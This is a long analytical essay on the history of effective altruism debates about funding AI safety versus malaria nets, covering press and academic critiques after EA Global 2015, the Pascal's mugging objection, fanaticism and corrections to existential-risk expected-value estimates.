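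He argued that MIRI did get feedback, because mathematicians soon find out whether a definition captures the intended idea. That is feedback on the mathematics, but it does not answer Kaufman's question of how MIRI would discover that it was solving the wrong problem.

### Whether malaria nets are proven

Poverty charities face a similar difficulty. In *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?* (December 2015), Dickens argued that nobody knew whether the total effect of malaria nets was good. Nets prevent malaria, but they might also raise the population, or lower it by encouraging families to have fewer children. People who become richer may also eat more factory-farmed animals. Dickens thought these indirect effects probably mattered more than preventing malaria, and nobody had measured them. He still encouraged people to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and objected only to the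 claim that doing so avoided speculation.

The disagreement turns on how large the indirect effects are, as two sets of invented numbers from the comments make clear:

| | Direct benefit | Average indirect effect | Standard deviation of indirect effect | Chance that nets do net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptical reader | 100 | 0 | 50 | about 2% |
| Dickens | 1 | 100 | 500 | about 42% |

Another commenter found it implausible that one surviving child could do enough harm to outweigh the value of the child's life. Others worried that Dickens's reasoning would also cast doubt on whether murder has bad consequences overall. Writers now call this problem long-term cluelessness, which *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* defines as having no clue which actions are likely to make the long-term future better or worse.

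A donor can avoid much of the problem by caring especially about people alive today, as one commenter suggested. Hurford could not easily do so, because he had agreed that the far future mattered most. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-16 saves one life in expectation. Hurford put the cost of saving a life with nets at about $2,500. To favor nets on expected value, counting only the lives they save directly, he had to believe that $2,500 spent on AI safety would lower the risk by less than 10^-16, which is a fairly bold claim.

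The case for proven causes is easier to defend if AI safety work may also do harm, which could cancel most or all of its benefits. In *Quotes*, a collection of more recent remarks on this danger, Karnofsky imagines alignment research that gets people excited about an approach that fails, when another would have worked.

### Indirect effects of saving lives

Donors who care about the far future have another reason to support poverty charities. Healthier and richer societies might be more stable and better at handling dangerous technology, so saving lives now could also make extinction less likely. Karnofsky raised this possibility in his exchange with Kaas. GiveWell later argued that such effects gave even someone who fully accepted Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* good reason to consider GiveWell's top charities.

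Suppose $2,500 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, while the same sum spent on nets saves one life. The number of future lives then determines how much better AI safety is. Now suppose that saving a life also lowers the risk of extinction, but by only a hundredth as much as the AI safety work does:

| Future lives | Advantage of AI safety if nets have no indirect effect | Advantage if they do |
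|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10,000 times | 99 times |
| 10^20 | 100 million times | 100 times |
| 10^52 | 10^40 times | 100 times |

The value of both donations now depends on the size of the future, so that size almost cancels out when a donor compares them, leaving the ratio between their effects on the risk. Kaas accepted that the gap was no longer astronomical once a donor counted these effects. A hundredfold advantage would still be enormous by the standards of ordinary charity, but a donor could plausibly overturn it by finding that AI safety work was less effective than it seemed.

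Kaas thought it would be "a fairly major coincidence" if saving lives in poor countries turned out to be the best way to make humanity safer. Aid designed to speed up economic growth should have a larger effect on humanity's safety, and growth might itself increase the danger by bringing risky technologies sooner. Hurford agreed that better education or scientific practice would help people face future threats, but he objected that donors still have to choose an organization to make those improvements, and nobody had measured how well any organization did so. A donor who funds malaria nets to reduce the risk of human extinction can't rely on the trials showing that nets prevent malaria.

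## Press and academic criticism after EA Global 2015

Until the summer of 2015, effective altruists argued about AI mostly among themselves, on blogs and forums that few outsiders read. Then a journalist wrote about the dispute for a general audience, and a philosopher and a web developer later published their own criticisms. These critics focused less on how donors should estimate expected value than on who was making the estimates and what those people might want to believe.

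### The conference at Google

EA Global took place at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. One attendee quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) called its panel on AI the "most hyped event" of the weekend. The speakers were Bostrom, Nate Soares of MIRI, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had given $10 million in January for research on making AI beneficial. HuffPost's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* noted that the location was ironic, since Musk had told his biographer that Google's co-founder Larry Page "could produce something evil by accident".

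Other speakers covered farm animals, cash grants to poor families, and careers in finance for people who planned to give away much of their pay. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed about $100 million a year of Google's giving, spoke just before the AI panel. Kaufman had thought he was on a panel, and when he discovered he was not, he wrote his talk, *Why Global Poverty?*, in two hours. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, told HuffPost that Google probably employed more effective altruists than any other company.

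### Matthews's article

The attendee whom the Chronicle quoted was Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had often written favourably about effective altruism. He explained his worries in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He still admired GiveWell's influence on donors and the movement's work on factory farming, but he made four charges about AI:

- The cause suited its advocates. People with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that computer science research would save the world.
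- The work might hasten the danger, because it was hard to see how anyone could make AI safer without doing more AI research.
- The membership was "very white, very male" and came largely from the tech industry, which left it with "intellectual blinders".
- AI was pushing poverty aside. Several attendees told him that, compared with AI, global poverty was a "rounding error".

He also thought that much of what he heard amounted to Pascal's mugging, a charge the blogger Scott Alexander disputed in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Another of his worries, which had little to do with AI, was that a movement that spends too much on promoting itself may become good at growing without becoming good at helping anyone. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces the passage in which he gave this warning.

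In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, the effective altruist Ryan Carey complained that Matthews had spent only a paragraph on whether AI was dangerous. In that paragraph, Matthews wondered whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, and whether AI might remain a tool. Carey replied that intelligence had given people their power over animals, and that even a tool could let one person rule everyone else. Neither discussed these questions in depth, and most of Matthews's article was about the people at the conference.

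### Poverty's place in the movement

In a passage quoted by Philanthropy Daily (2015), Matthews explained that the callous-sounding phrase "rounding error" referred to Bostrom's estimates of future lives, which were so large that ending poverty would barely change the total. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that dismissing the suffering of poor people was still indefensible. They said that only a minority of members focused on AI, and that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and two other groups still worked mainly on poor countries.

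In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), on Slate Star Codex, Alexander cited figures on effective altruists' interest in AI. Of 813 people who answered the latest survey of effective altruists, 77 had given to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Respondents ranked global poverty first among ten causes and AI fifth. Alexander thought even these results exaggerated interest in AI, because websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicize the survey. He had not attended the conference, but its programme listed about thirty events, one explicitly about AI and two about existential risk more generally.

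Alexander suspected that effective altruists were only giving AI risk an equal hearing, and that this looked like giving it control because hardly anyone outside the movement took it seriously. He estimated that donors gave about $50 billion a year to fight global poverty, while all work on AI risk cost less than $5 million. Someone who told every listener to donate to AI risk work might therefore mean only that it should get more than one ten-thousandth of the money. Alexander gave less than a third of his own donations to AI causes and said he didn't know whether other people should give to them.

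A reader called Jiro pointed out that Matthews had described a trend, which figures for a single year cannot refute. Alexander agreed that he had no earlier survey for comparison, but his impression was that AI's share had fallen since 2010, when LessWrong readers made up much of the movement. Shulman, in the same discussion, saw some movement toward AI. Open Philanthropy had just put $1 million into a programme of AI research grants alongside Musk, although the week before it had also given $25 million to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash in East Africa.

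These figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI already dominated the movement's giving. They are compatible with Matthews's other claim, that its share was growing, and have no bearing on his complaint about how AI's supporters spoke to everyone else. The only evidence for that complaint was testimony, some of it from inside the movement. One attendee who commented on Carey's reply had heard the same reasoning at the conference and thought some people had been overconfident. A supporter of poverty charities, who had missed the event, wrote that people committed to fighting poverty often seemed to be regarded as beginners who had not yet understood effective altruism.

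Some critics wanted the movement to disown its AI supporters. Kaufman preferred poverty reduction as a cause, but in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) he argued that even readers who were sure AI research was a waste of money should not drive these supporters out.

### Whether AI safety work hastens the danger

Carey thought Matthews had overlooked most of the work on AI risk. Some people briefed politicians or rallied researchers, and others worked on strategy and forecasts, none of which required building more capable machines. The technical researchers were trying to make safety advance faster than capability. Russell, for instance, had recommended more work on how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, and less on refining deep neural networks. Carey said it would be odd if all these approaches made a catastrophe more likely.

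Matthews's charge could still hold if only some approaches backfired. One project that greatly sped up AI could outweigh many harmless ones, and publicity about how powerful AI might become could attract people who wanted to build it. Four months after the panel, Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what others would do with the technology, and it became one of the leading developers of advanced AI. This makes the charge look stronger than it did in 2015. It applies much less to MIRI's mathematics or to a briefing for politicians, so a donor who took it seriously would have had to judge each project separately.

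### Srinivasan's review

Academic critics had mostly attacked effective altruism for its approach to poverty. In July 2015 *Boston Review* published an essay by Singer with responses from eleven people (listed in HistPhil's *From the Editors*, 2015). Two of them, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton, argued that poor countries need better political institutions more than they need donors, and neither mentioned AI or extinction.

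The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a similar political criticism that September and extended it to AI. Her essay *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in the *London Review of Books*. She was not entirely hostile to the book, since she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly halfway through reading it.

Srinivasan's argument about method started from the book's calculations. MacAskill measured benefits in years of healthy life. If a blind 20-year-old will live to 70, and blindness reduces quality of life to 40 per cent, a cure is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 healthy years. He used a similar approach to advise an Oxford student on whether to enter politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on the same course had become members of Parliament, and he valued the student's attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what figure he would give for becoming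 an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Answering would mean putting a value and a probability on a society unlike any that exists, and she thought that when figures are so uncertain, people end up relying on common sense anyway.

She was more worried that people could get "exactly what we want to hear" from such a calculation, and AI was her example. Relying on Matthews's account of the conference, she wrote that people in Silicon Valley had started with a humanitarian argument and concluded that the world should spend more money on computers. This didn't surprise her, since most people would like to believe their own work matters enormously.

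Her other main argument was that effective altruism does not address the causes of misery, among which she named debt, war, international finance and the exploitation of labour. She thought the movement studied power only to fit in with it. This objection applies to malaria nets as much as to AI. She accepted that nothing in the movement's principles ruled out supporting a revolution, but argued that its members took the world as given and asked what one more person could add.

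None of this implies that AI is safe. Srinivasan did not discuss whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine or what it would do, although her title invites readers to laugh at the idea. People can reach a true conclusion by a method that flatters them, so even if AI turned out to be extremely dangerous, she could be right that the movement's calculations were not a reliable way to find out.

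Her two arguments are somewhat in tension. She objected to effective altruists prioritizing AI on the basis of very uncertain figures, but she also wanted them to consider political changes whose results are very uncertain. She would probably answer that politics calls for an understanding of history instead of a calculation. This answer has some merit, because there are earlier revolutions and cases of debt relief to study but no earlier superintelligence.

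A point-by-point reply on the EA Forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, treated political change like any other cause. The writer argued that effective altruists should multiply the value of a new system by the chance of bringing it about, and pursue it if the result beats the alternatives. He thought most members held back because attempts to design new economic systems had gone badly. He denied that they avoided whatever was hard to calculate, since they were unusually willing to bet on unlikely successes when it came to existential risk. But he agreed that they were probably biased towards the political status quo.

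He thought one version of her criticism would be the most worrying if it were true. Suppose a reform will succeed only if a thousand people campaign for it. Each of them, deciding alone, may see no point in joining, even though together they could achieve more than by donating separately. Adding up what one more person can do may miss such opportunities.

### Self-interest and narrow membership

Matthews and Srinivasan both suggested that AI appealed to people in technology because it made their own work important. The EA Forum reply countered that the movement's leaders, the people around GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, had started with poverty and, in GiveWell's case, American education too. Hardly any of them had a background in computing, and they had come to support AI safety work after several years of argument.

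Carey gave examples from the AI side. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI and had to change his plans. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Russell was an established professor of AI who became concerned while on sabbatical. Carey complained that critics would call advocates of prioritizing AI risk uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. A commenter added that some people had gone into computer science because they were worried about AI, the reverse of the order Matthews had assumed.

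Professional interest can also lead people to dismiss AI risk, since someone who earns a living by making AI more capable has an obvious reason not to believe that it might kill everyone. The leaders' histories make a career motive unlikely for them, but are little evidence about the motives of a donor who works at Google. They also don't rule out vanity, which can affect philosophers as well as programmers. Hurford had already remarked that saving the world carried more status among effective altruists than handing out bed nets.

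The make-up of the group is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because people who work with computers are likely to notice a real danger early but also likely to believe in an imaginary one that flatters them. The conclusions of people who have studied the arguments and have nothing to gain would be more informative.

Motives matter more when a claim rests on someone's judgement. A donor who hears that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe cannot check the figure like a proof and has to trust the person giving it. Most of the figures in this dispute rested on judgement, so Matthews gave donors a good reason to look for opinions from outside the movement, but not a reason to think the probability was low. Matthews (2026) later treated his opponents' forecasts with much more respect in *The AI people have been right a lot*.

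The charge of narrow membership applies even if members are sincere, because people with similar educations and jobs may fail to think of the same objections. The Centre for Effective Altruism partly accepted this criticism and said it employed someone full-time to make the movement more inclusive. One commenter on the EA Forum thread, who described herself as a brown immigrant woman in her forties with a career in marketing, didn't feel that the movement had other members like her. Still, much the same membership had ranked poverty first in the survey, so its make-up alone cannot explain the interest in AI.

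### Cegłowski's talk

In a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that the danger was imaginary. He published the text on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He divided his case into "inside" arguments about whether the idea is correct and "outside" arguments about what sort of people believe it and what it does to them.

Several of Cegłowski's inside arguments were about the limits of intelligence. He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. These examples show that the cleverer side can lose a contest, but people have also driven many species to extinction, often without trying. His better point was that intelligence depends heavily on the rest of civilization. He thought Intel's best chip designers would need centuries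 to make a microchip if they were stranded on an island. But an AI with access to the internet and other people's factories would be in a much stronger position than the castaways.

He also argued that real progress in AI came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks. Such a system has no part that it could keep adjusting to make itself more intelligent, and could improve only by retraining on more data. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but the objection is weaker now that language models can write software and so help people build and train their successors.

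He also argued that programmers cannot even make a secure webcam, so they are unlikely to get the values of a self-improving machine right at the first attempt. Karnofsky had said something similar about the Singularity Institute's plans. The argument supports a different conclusion from the one he drew. It is a reason to doubt that safety research will succeed, but it makes self-improving machines more frightening if they are possible.

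To illustrate the outside view, Cegłowski imagined visitors in robes who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming. A sensible person, he argued, would still conclude that they belonged to a cult. He saw the same signs in the fear of AI, with its all-powerful being, several routes to immortality and urgent need for money. The appeal to trillions of future people reminded him of communism, under which people had to put up with shortages because the authorities were occupied with fixing the world.

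Cegłowski's own opening example shows the limits of this test. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounded at least as strange as a dangerous computer, but Cegłowski called it a legitimate concern. Physicists at Los Alamos were able to calculate that the margin of safety was satisfactory because they understood nuclear reactions. He thought people understood minds about as well as alchemists had understood chemistry, which is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster and confident predictions that nothing will go wrong.

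At the end of the talk, Cegłowski returned to the bomb, comparing people who worried about superintelligence to physicists so absorbed in whether it would ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the urgent problems were surveillance and the ways people could use machine learning to exploit one another. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) took the near-term misuse of AI to be his main concern, then answered his other arguments in turn.

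He may have been right that the people who ran technology companies neglected these problems, but he offered little evidence that they did so because of superintelligence. Companies that collect personal data already have a strong commercial reason to ignore complaints about surveillance. By Alexander's estimate, spending on the study of AI risk was still under $5 million a year, too little to take much money away from anything else.

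## Whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging

When Matthews raised doubts about AI at the conference, people commonly replied that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because so many people might live in the future. Ball (2021) reproduces the passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*. Matthews objected that by this reasoning a donor should also pay a wizard who asks for $10 to cast a spell to save humanity from extinction.

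Matthews also put the objection in numbers, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes at length. A $1,000 gift to MIRI might lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, or by only 10^-66. With Bostrom's 10^52 future lives at stake, the first figure means 10^35 expected lives saved, and the second means less than a trillionth of one. Matthews did not believe anyone understood AI well enough to say which figure was closer, and he thought the case for donating depended on knowing.

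A donor who maximizes expected value does not need to know which figure is right. If the two are equally likely, their average is about 5 × 10^-18, and the gift saves 5 × 10^34 expected lives. If the larger figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the gift saves 10^33 expected lives. But in both cases the result depends almost entirely on the most hopeful guess, and someone can always make a more hopeful one.

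### Alexander's chain of coincidences

Alexander replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10^-66. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. A tornado carries the man off, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then lands on his face, with news of a tie between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders in the presidential election and lottery results showing that he has won for the second week in a row.

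| Event | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado carries him off in a given second | 10^-12 |
| A meteorite hits him | 10^-16 |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10^-15 |
| Trump and Sanders are the candidates | 10^-4 |
| The election is a tie | 10^-2 |
| He wins the lottery twice in a row | 10^-16 |
| All of these | 10^-65 |

On Matthews's smaller figure, a gift to MIRI is a tenth as likely to work as this story is to happen. One of the story's probabilities soon looked far too low, because within a year Trump had won the Republican nomination and Sanders had come second for the Democratic one. But changing it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 only raises the overall probability to 10^-62, so Alexander's point still holds.

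Alexander thought rough numbers could settle a question if every believable value gave the same answer. His example was an 80,000 Hours calculation in which a year of treating patients gives them about 4 years of healthy life, while the doctor could give other people 300 by donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary. The donations would still do more good if the first figure were fifty times too low. He thought Matthews could defeat the argument for existential risk work only with numbers that nobody would believe. He argued that people who add zeroes until a calculation agrees with their intuition have given up the way of thinking that started effective altruism.

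A reader pointed out that ordinary events can have probabilities this small, such as the 10^-67 chance that a ten-sided die lands on the same number 68 times in a row. Another reader, John Schilling, replied that anyone who saw this happen should conclude that the die was rigged. His reply supports Alexander's argument, because the chance of having misunderstood the situation sets a minimum for almost any probability. But that minimum also applies to the chance that a gift does harm.

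### When a gift might do harm

Alexander discussed only the chance that a gift succeeds. A reader called Isaac objected that a donor has to guess at many specific future events, including new dangers that the gift creates. For example, slowing AI research might leave people less able to stop an asteroid.

Suppose a donation has a 3 in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.9 in a billion chance of causing one. The donation then lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. If the second figure is instead 3.1 in a billion, the donation raises the risk by the same amount. None of these probabilities is absurdly small, but a donor who can't tell whether the second figure is 2.9 or 3.1 does not know whether to give.

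A sceptic therefore doesn't need a probability as small as 10^-66 to doubt the case for donating. Someone who thinks the gift is as likely to raise the risk by 1 in 10 billion as to lower it by that much should expect it to achieve nothing. But even a slight lean one way changes the answer. If the donor is 51 per cent confident that the gift helps and 49 per cent confident that it harms, the expected reduction in risk is 0.02 × 10^-10, or 2 × 10^-12. Multiplied by 10^52 lives, this comes to 2 × 10^40 expected lives saved. Reading a persuasive blog post could produce a lean that small, so the lean seems to deserve more suspicion than any of the tiny probabilities Matthews made up.

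Carey complained in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that Matthews had given reasons to be unsure but treated them as reasons to be almost certain of failure. He argued that someone who is merely unsure should choose a probability closer to 50 per cent than to 10^-50. This is reasonable for a question such as whether human-level AI is possible, but not for the effect of a $1,000 donation, which nobody expects to have an even chance of saving the world.

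A commenter who had also attended the conference defended Matthews, arguing that a 25 per cent chance was plainly too high for a $1,000 gift but that nobody could say how low a sensible estimate might go. Carey answered that a donor should start from how often people had succeeded when they tried to make other technologies safer. That would be a better basis than intuition, but it would give a success rate for whole fields of research, which a donor would still have to divide among thousands of gifts.

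### Wiblin's comparison with elections

Robert Wiblin, who spoke at the conference, had answered the mugging charge three years earlier in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). He used the usual margins of victory and the number of campaigners to estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Like Beckstead, who had made the same point about voting, he noted that nobody rejects campaigning just because the chance of success is small.

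Wiblin guessed that a talented person who spent a whole career trying to avert a global catastrophe had a chance of success ten to a hundred times lower than the campaigner's. That puts the chance between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, but the payoff is far larger. He saw no point between the two cases at which people should stop trusting expected value.

He also argued that any fixed cut-off would lead to strange conclusions. If people should ignore chances below 1 in 10 million, someone with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe should not attempt it, but a hundred such people considering the same project together should, because their combined chance would be about 1 in a million.

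The comparison shows that long odds are not absurd in themselves, but it is a weaker defence of AI safety work, because a campaigner can look up the results of past elections and knows which candidate the work helps. A reader of the post added that a charity's claim to be the best use of money is hardly evidence, since frauds and people with inflated opinions of themselves would say the same. They suggested asking for achievements in mathematics or computer science, which competent researchers would already have and frauds would find hard to fake. Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute for something similar.

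### The 2015 calculation

Four months after Matthews's article, Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, set out what someone working on AI safety might believe:

1. There is a 10 per cent chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
2. There is a 30 per cent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
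3. Five suitable researchers who start now and continue for their whole careers would raise the odds of solving it by 1 per cent of that, or 0.3 percentage points.
4. The team therefore has a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.03 per cent chance of making such an AI significantly better aligned with human values. Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000.

To check the third step, Wiblin noted that five people would increase the existing effort by 20 per cent. He was happy for critics to argue that the numbers were far too optimistic, that the work might backfire, or that it should wait, but he objected when they used the phrase "Pascal's mugging" instead of making those arguments.

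His figures can also be used to answer Matthews's question about $1,000. Suppose a researcher costs $100,000 a year for 40 years, or $4 million in total. A $1,000 gift pays for one four-thousandth of that career, so it has a 1 in 67 million chance of making the difference between success and failure. If failure would kill the seven billion people then alive, the gift saves about 105 of them in expectation. The same sum spent on malaria nets saves 0.4 lives, at Hurford's figure of $2,500 per life.

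| Change to Wiblin's first three figures | Present lives saved by $1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| One figure ten times lower | 10.5 |
| Two figures ten times lower | about 1 |
| All three ten times lower | about 0.1 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | 0.4 |

This comparison excludes future generations. AI safety beats malaria nets unless the estimate is more than about 260 times too high, but the estimate depends on three guesses about a technology that did not exist, so it could easily be that far off. A donor who thinks so has an ordinary reason to prefer malaria nets.

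Some readers objected that Wiblin was defending a better argument than the one they usually heard. One said that most of the arguments for existential risk work they came across used reasoning like Bostrom's. Another quoted a *New Yorker* profile that retold Bostrom's calculation about minute reductions in risk, and expected people to keep talking about Pascal's mugging as long as the best-known academic on that side argued this way. Others replied that Yudkowsky had rejected such reasoning in his talks, and that it was a fallback against people who thought the work would almost certainly fail.

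The attendee who defended Matthews under Carey's post had heard the argument at the conference too. Alexander had written that the AI risk movement did not depend on the argument or use it very often. That was true of MIRI, which had disowned the argument, but these reports suggest that the movement's ordinary members used it more than he claimed.

### The size of the danger and the chance of averting it

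Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives what it calls the standard answer to the charge, which is that work to reduce AI risk has something more like a 1 per cent chance of success, far higher than the astronomically small chances in the thought experiment. This answer depends on the 1 per cent estimate. Advocates sometimes support the estimate by pointing out that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, but that doesn't show how likely one person is to prevent it.

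A later post on the EA Forum used a story to distinguish the probability of a bad outcome from the probability that you can prevent it. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you say that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. He is right about the chance of hell, but that gives you no reason to pay him, because you still have almost no reason to think that he controls the coin.

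Alexander had made a similar mistake. He challenged Matthews to apply his figure of 10^-66 to asteroids, because astronomers estimate that the yearly chance of a giant impact is far higher. But Matthews's figure was for how much a donation reduces a risk, and the chance of an impact does not show how much $1,000 would reduce it.

Wiblin's post ended by saying that the safety problem might turn out to be imaginary, fairly easy, a close call, or almost impossible. Extra work makes the most difference if the problem is a close call. If it is almost impossible, the danger is greatest, but a donation is nearly useless. Wiblin thought people had not yet done enough work to know which was true, and that this uncertainty was a poor reason to assume the work was pointless.

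The coin story's author believed that individuals did have a reasonable chance of making a difference, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone who knows a president or the head of an AI company. A reader answered that anyone with that much influence could also make things worse. The reader said that most people in AI safety think some respected projects increase the danger but disagree about which ones.

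Matthews wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong to dismiss AI, and listed what some of the people he met in 2015 had since done. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety. Their careers show that one person could have a large effect on the field. It is harder to say whether these effects made a catastrophe less likely, since Anthropic also builds some of the most capable AI systems.

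### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon recommended this in the eighteenth century, and several philosophers have defended versions of it since. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) rejects two of their arguments.

Nick Smith argued that people cannot work out probabilities exactly, so any rule for making decisions has to tolerate small errors. He concluded that if people may ignore an outcome with zero probability, they may also ignore one with a probability very slightly above zero. Wilkinson replied that a fixed threshold would itself need some tolerance. Someone who may ignore a chance of 1 in a billion may then ignore 2 in a billion, then 3, and eventually any chance at all.

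Bradley Monton argued that following expected value works well over a long series of bets, but that people live only once, and nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-billion bets to succeed. Wilkinson accepted that this might matter to someone choosing for their own benefit, but thought it mattered less in ethics, where a great many people make such choices and some of the bets succeed. A reader of Wiblin's 2012 post had made a similar point about everyone who might take up the same cause.

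Calling something a Pascal's mugging also requires a threshold for how small the probability must be. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that a chance of at least one in a million shouldn't count, because people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots train for it even though few expect it ever to happen to them.

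The post also shows that a risk can easily be divided into parts that each fall below a threshold. It estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and after crossing once a day for 50 years would have had about a 13 per cent chance of being hurt. AI safety work can be divided in the same way. On Wiblin's figures, the odds for a researcher's whole career are well above one in a million, but the odds for a $1,000 gift that funds part of that career are well below it.

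A commenter proposed judging a probability by the evidence for it rather than by its size. If good astronomical models showed that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, a donor should accept the figure. A more or less made-up number that could be wrong by many powers of ten deserves much less trust. This is close to what Karnofsky had told Beckstead in 2010, and it is the most defensible form of the Pascal's mugging objection. It applies to Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 as much as to Matthews's 10^-17, because little evidence supports either. The poster agreed that weak evidence was a problem, but preferred to lower the estimate accordingly and then use it like any other.

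### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson took the opposite side from Buffon and defended what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure benefit. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets and certainly save one life, or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives that would not otherwise exist.

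Wilkinson admitted that preferring the research seems wrong to most people, including him. But people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

One of his arguments, which he took from Beckstead, moves from the sure benefit to the gamble in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 is surely better than saving one for certain. Lowering the probability by another millionth of itself also seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enough, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. After about 39 million steps, the chance of saving anyone has fallen to 10^-17. If each option is better than the one before it, this gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

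To avoid this conclusion, one must accept that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning it. Wilkinson conceded that many people would find this easier to accept than fanaticism. He had stronger arguments, including one against a common way to avoid fanaticism, which is to cap the total value that good outcomes can have. If past happy lives count toward the cap, whether to take a gamble today can depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt, even though nothing anyone does now can affect them.

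The philosophers who have studied the problem since have not found a comfortable way out. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must do one of three things:

- It gives up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.
- It passes up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- It denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

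*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) questions the arguments for fanaticism that appeal to remote times and places. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defends one of these, the Egyptology argument.

Even a donor who accepts fanaticism has no particular reason to choose AI safety. The positronium research in Wilkinson's example offers infinitely many lives, so it beats both malaria nets and Bostrom's 10^52 lives, and someone could always propose a stranger project with a larger possible benefit. Wilkinson's donor also knows that the gamble can't make the world worse. To distinguish MIRI's work from other long shots, its supporters had to show that it was likely to help.

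### Thorstad's corrections

Another response to the mugging is to question the size of the payoff. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Bostrom's smallest reductions in risk are much larger than they look. In Bostrom's cautious estimate, humanity survives for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, it must be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. Estimates of the risk this century are often between 15 and 20 per cent, around 100,000 times higher.

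People alive now can probably affect the risk in their own century but not in most later ones. Thorstad therefore asks what it is worth to lower the risk in this century alone. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction, which saves 1,000 lives if every century carries a 1 per cent risk, is worth 10^9 × 10^-8 divided by whatever the risk per century is:

| Risk in every century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
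| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Almost none after this century | 100 million |

The reduction in risk is worth less in a more dangerous world, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. This is a problem for advocates who stress how many dangers humanity faces. Thorstad adds that the future population may be small even without a catastrophe. If birth rates stabilize at about 1.66 children per woman, one projection puts the number of future people at no more than 30 billion, and the same reduction in risk would save at most 300 of them.

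These corrections hardly affect the comparison based on Wiblin's figures, which counted only people alive in 2015. They matter to donors who think those figures are too optimistic and rely instead on the number of people who could live in the future.

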